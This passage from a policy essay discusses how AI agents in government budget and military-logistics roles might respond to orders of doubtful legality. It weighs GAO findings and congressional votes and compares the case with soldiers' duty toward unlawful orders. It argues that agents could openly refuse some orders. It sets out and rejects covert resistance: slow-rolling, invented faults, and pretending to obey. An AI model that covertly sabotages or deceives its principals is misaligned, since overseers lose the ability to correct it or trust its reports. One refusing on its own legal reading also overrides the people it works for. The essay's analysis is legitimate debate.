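| Audit office | 80% | 15% | 84% | 19% |
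| Chamber voting nearly on party lines | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

The last column matters because GAO often clears the executive, and an agent that gives weight to its findings should also give weight to its clearances. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the order looks like an ordinary delay and the agent starts at 20 percent, the same audit finding raises the probability only to 57 percent.

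Several findings may also amount to one piece of evidence. When 38 senators quote the 1973 House report, their letter adds little evidence beyond the report. An agent should also weigh the executive's legal opinions by how much evidence they add. If lawyers who approve nearly every use of force approve another, the agent should barely change its estimate of whether the action is legal. It should change its estimate much more if they object, as when the acting head of OLC thought the 60-day clock applied to Libya.

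The agent should weigh the probability that the act is illegal against the harm of each possible mistake. If that probability is 84 percent, the act is about five times as likely to be illegal as legal, so refusing makes sense only if a wrongful refusal would do less than about five times the harm of wrongful compliance. At 55 percent, the limit falls to about 1.2 times. Before refusing, the agent should also see whether a milder response would prevent most of the harm.

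Critics can object that invented percentages make a guess look like a calculation and let whoever sets them control the result, but the agent does not need exact figures. If the audit office made twice as many mistakes, and issued findings against 30 percent of legal acts, its finding would still raise a 50 percent probability of illegality to 73 percent. The agent should not refuse based on an estimate that depends on small changes in the figures. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people must be able to tell an agent's good-faith reading of the law from a rationalization. This is easier to check if the agent records which findings it counted and how much weight it gave them.

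### Changing the parties and capturing the source

People should be willing to accept any of these rules with the parties reversed, and each rule should still work if someone captured the audit office or the chamber.

The 2014 prisoner exchange for Sergeant Bergdahl, which GAO called illegal and Barack Obama's Justice Department called lawful, is useful for the first test. Republicans who wanted officials to heed GAO then should want agents to heed it on Trump's spending holds, and Democrats who want agents to heed it now should accept that the same rule would have applied to Obama. A rule that treats every vote of a chamber as binding does badly on this test, because an opposition House could halt a President's programs, even ones Congress had enacted, with one party-line vote.

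Following the executive's lawyers is even-handed, since every President has his own. But the President controls those lawyers, so this approach fails to guard against capture. Waiting for a court does best on both even-handedness and resistance to capture, but only in disputes that judges will hear.

An agent that weighs evidence can pass the reversal test if its designers publish each source's weight before they know which party will benefit. Capture is a harder problem, partly because a captured office can simply fail to report violations. If the Senate confirmed Eric Ueland and GAO stopped finding violations, an agent using the old weights would treat each clearance as strong evidence that a hold was legal. The weights would have to change with the office's record, but an agent that declared GAO captured would be taking a side in a political dispute.

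The agent can avoid much of this by reading the reasons given for a finding. Anyone can check GAO's argument in the Ukraine decision against the text of the Impoundment Control Act, and the argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. A vote without stated reasons gives the agent no argument to check, so capture of the chamber does more to reduce the vote's value as evidence.

### Soldiers and manifestly unlawful orders

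Military law presumes that an order is lawful, which favors obedience when a soldier is in doubt. Maurer quotes the manual for courts-martial, under which a soldier disobeys an order "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* quotes the appeal over the My Lai massacre, in which the court held that obedience is no excuse if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a man of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

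This rule does not help a soldier who objects that Congress has not authorized a war. Nohle (2026), in *Reforming Military Obedience*, explains that soldiers may consider only some of the legal limits on their government, mainly those that protect human dignity. She cites the cases of Michael New, an Army medic who refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia, arguing that the deployment was illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and neither the military courts nor the D.C. Circuit let him use disobedience to challenge the deployment's legality.

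Nohle wants soldiers to have a legal right to refuse orders that break constitutional or international limits on war. She argues that military effectiveness is valuable only when the government uses force within those limits. She answers the fear of mass disobedience with research showing that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and that people tend to obey too much. Maurer is more cautious. He would keep the presumption that orders are lawful, but would define an unlawful order to include one that violates the constitutional powers of the branches. He would also encourage soldiers in doubt to ask a superior, and give military lawyers a firmer role in reviewing orders.

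Nohle's reassurance does not carry over to AI agents because it depends on how people behave, and thousands of copies of one agent could all refuse at once. Her argument that a soldier should not suffer the moral injury of fighting an illegal war does not obviously apply to software either. So there is a good case for setting agents' threshold for refusal close to the one for soldiers in combat.

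The threshold for asking questions should be much lower. Maurer suggests that soldiers are less likely to question an order if it comes from a high rank, concerns a routine task, and comes from someone they trust. Most orders given to an agent that processes thousands of supply requests a day will meet all three conditions. Unlike a soldier under fire, the agent can ask for a legal explanation without endangering anyone if it asks early enough. Office work also differs from combat. Lawfare notes that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, although O'Keefe and colleagues consider it unclear exactly how far this right extends.

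### Four responses to three orders

The agent can comply, ask for the legal basis in writing, flag the problem to a human, decline openly, or combine these responses.

| Response | Hold money until it expires on 30 September | Support strikes on day 61 | Support strikes after both chambers direct withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | The money lapses, and normally only Congress can replace it | Strikes may kill people illegally, which nobody can undo | The same deaths, against the recorded will of both chambers |
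| Ask for the written basis | A short delay that the agency can make up if the agent asks early | No delay if the agent asks before the deadline | The same, but the answer has to deal with the vote |
| Flag to a human | Almost no cost | Almost no cost | Almost no cost |
| Decline openly | An official makes the entry by hand | Missing supplies could cost lives, which nobody can undo | The same danger to troops |

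### Holding money until 30 September

Suppose an official tells an AI budget agent to keep a grant program's money on hold until the fiscal year ends, and GAO has already found the hold illegal. The agent should first ask which lawful ground applies. This question is easy to write because the Impoundment Control Act allows few possible answers. The President may have sent Congress a special message, or something outside the agency's control may have delayed the program.

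Staff need weeks to review applications and sign awards, so the agent should work out the latest date they can start and ask well before it. An official who receives the question on 29 September can let the deadline pass.

The agent should also send GAO's decision, with that date, to the budget officer and the agency's lawyers. The person who passed on the order may not know that the decision exists, or that a small change to a spending schedule will cancel a program. Sending it would also create a record that would help a court or a later investigation. Lawfare discusses whether Congress could have government agents report to it automatically. If Congress enacted such a duty, everyone would know about the reports in advance, but without one, an agent that sent internal files to a committee would be leaking them.

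If the agent gets no adequate answer, it should decline to enter the hold. At the illustrative 84 percent, refusal is reasonable unless a mistaken refusal would do more than five times the harm of letting the money lapse illegally. Here a mistaken refusal would do very little harm, because an official can enter the hold by hand in minutes. The official then has to take personal responsibility for an act that GAO has called illegal.

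An OMB memorandum defending the hold would not necessarily change this. For a pocket rescission, the agent should give the Supreme Court's 2025 order a little weight in the government's favor, because it mostly concerned who could sue.

The agent should not release the money on its own. Nobody has authorized it to make that spending decision, and committing more than OMB has made available would violate the Antideficiency Act. It can offer to prepare the awards for signature, so that the agency can still spend the money if a judge intervenes or an official reconsiders.

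### Supporting strikes on day 61

Suppose that a commander tells a logistics agent to supply bombs and fuel for air strikes on the sixty-first day after the President's report. Congress has not authorized the operation, and neither chamber has voted on it. The agent does not need a legislative finding, because the deadline is in a statute. It does need to know whether one of the statute's few exceptions applies, which it can usually learn from public records.

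The President may also claim that hostilities have ended. That claim would conflict with an order to supply new strikes, and an agent could expose the contradiction by asking in writing for the legal basis. In July 2026 the answer would have been that a new war had begun with a new clock, but the request would at least have made an officer write this down.

The government would probably soon start pasting a standard paragraph into every reply. Even so, written reasons can expose a weak legal position, as the self-contradictory White House statement of 23 June did.

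An agent's refusal is much more dangerous in a war than in a budget office. O'Keefe and colleagues, in the proceedings of their Cambridge workshop, describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allied soldiers who rely on it. A supply agent could do the same by holding back interceptor missiles. The agent should therefore keep supplying air defence, medical evacuation and anything the troops need to withdraw, whatever it concludes about the deadline. The War Powers Resolution itself allows more time when the troops' safety requires it.

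For new offensive strikes, the agent should start raising the legal question a week or two before the 60-day deadline. From day 61, it should require a named officer to confirm each order, and its request for confirmation should state the legal question. If no officer will confirm the order, the agent should decline, because a commander who won't take responsibility for a strike isn't entitled to have a machine take it for him. If an officer does confirm it, the agent should comply unless the strike is manifestly unlawful for another reason, such as targeting civilians.

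This leaves the agent supporting a war that is probably illegal, which is a serious drawback. But the alternative is worse, because the developer's reading of the word "hostilities" would decide whether an army could fight. A rule that made agents stop on 2 May 2026 would also have made them stop supplying the Libyan campaign on 21 May 2011. Some opponents of both wars would gladly accept both stoppages, but most supporters of either President would not.

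### Supporting strikes after both chambers direct withdrawal

Suppose the same order comes after the House and Senate have passed a concurrent resolution directing the President to withdraw. The vote raises the likelihood that the order is illegal less than one might expect. Such a resolution probably has no legal force, and the June resolution did not state that the war was illegal. Because a few Republicans supported it, the vote was more informative than a party-line vote, but the agent should not give it as much weight as a detailed legal decision.

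As Anderson argues, the vote weakens the executive's claim that Congress has accepted its past practice. The agent should give less weight to the parts of any legal opinion that depend on that claim and the same weight as before to the rest.

If an agent refuses on day 61 because of its own reading of a statute, critics can say that its developer is making policy. That criticism is weaker after both chambers have voted for the resolution, because elected majorities have asked for the same result. Openly declining offensive support is therefore easier to defend after the vote than on day 61, even though the estimated probability has hardly changed.

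A legislature's finding of illegality still does not justify a general refusal. From January 2027, both chambers can vote for withdrawal on party lines, and an agent that stopped after every such vote would give the opposition a veto over the next war. The agent should instead ask for confirmation from someone who speaks for the President, including a written explanation of why he is not complying. A local commander cannot give this, because Congress addressed its resolution to the President. The agent should decline new offensive work until it has the explanation, but defensive supplies should continue, as the June resolution allowed.

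An agent would also have to keep its information current. On 23 July, a month after the resolution passed, the Senate rejected a similar measure. According to CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions to force Trump to abandon Iran* (2026), Republicans argued that withdrawing during the fighting would constrain the administration, and Senator John Kennedy warned of "a huge blow to American credibility". Agents required to stop in June and stay stopped would have been enforcing a decision that the Senate no longer supported.

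### Many copies refusing at once

When one official refuses an order, another may carry it out. Officials have different training and opinions, so they won't all make the same mistake. Copies of one model, however, will usually reach the same conclusion. An 84 percent chance that an act is illegal leaves about a one in six chance that it is legal, and if it is, every copy that refuses makes the same mistake on the same day. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralized and brittle.

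Obedience is also risky at scale. In the Lawfare agenda's scenario, a President commands a coordinated "swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats" instead of overseeing a fragmented bureaucracy. If every copy of an agent complies with an illegal spending hold, no reluctant official will slow it down. O'Keefe and colleagues write that whoever designs law-following agents must be comfortable with having their interpretive choices carried out automatically and on a large scale.

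A department can limit the damage by having one agent raise a legal doubt and the others use the answer. If ten thousand agents sent the same warning, officials would learn to ignore it. The developer should publish the rule for refusals before the government buys the system, so that commanders can plan for it. The department also needs enough trained people to take over any task an agent may decline. Without them, an open refusal would shut down the work instead of handing the decision back to a human. Using several different models might reduce shared mistakes, but only a little if companies train them on much the same material.

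### Why covert resistance is ruled out

An agent should go no further than open refusal. It should not deliberately lose a file or work slowly, invent a technical fault, or claim to have done something it has not.

The best argument for covert resistance is that human officials have sometimes used it well. A clerk who delays an illegal order may prevent more harm than one who objects and loses the job. Forethought lists the loss of people who could "slow-roll" such orders as a danger of automated government. And if an agent refuses openly, the government can replace it with a more obedient one the same day.

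But an agent that hides its resistance also hides its mistakes. Nobody could correct the one in six refusals that were wrong, because nobody would know about them. A commander who believes that missiles are on the way may send soldiers to a place they cannot defend without them. If the agent declares its refusal, the commander has time to find another supplier.

Covert resistance also fails the reversal and capture tests. Anyone who can train agents to sabotage one President's illegal orders can train them to sabotage the next President's legal ones, and the public could not tell the two apart. An agent that only pretended to obey its users would be as hard to monitor as the agents Hernandez Delgado warns about, which only pretend to follow the law.

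Finally, secrecy would undermine the legislature the agent was supposed to be helping, because Congress cannot supervise what it does not know about. Open refusal leaves a record. If the government switches to a compliant agent in response, somebody has to order the switch, and a committee can later ask who ordered it and why.
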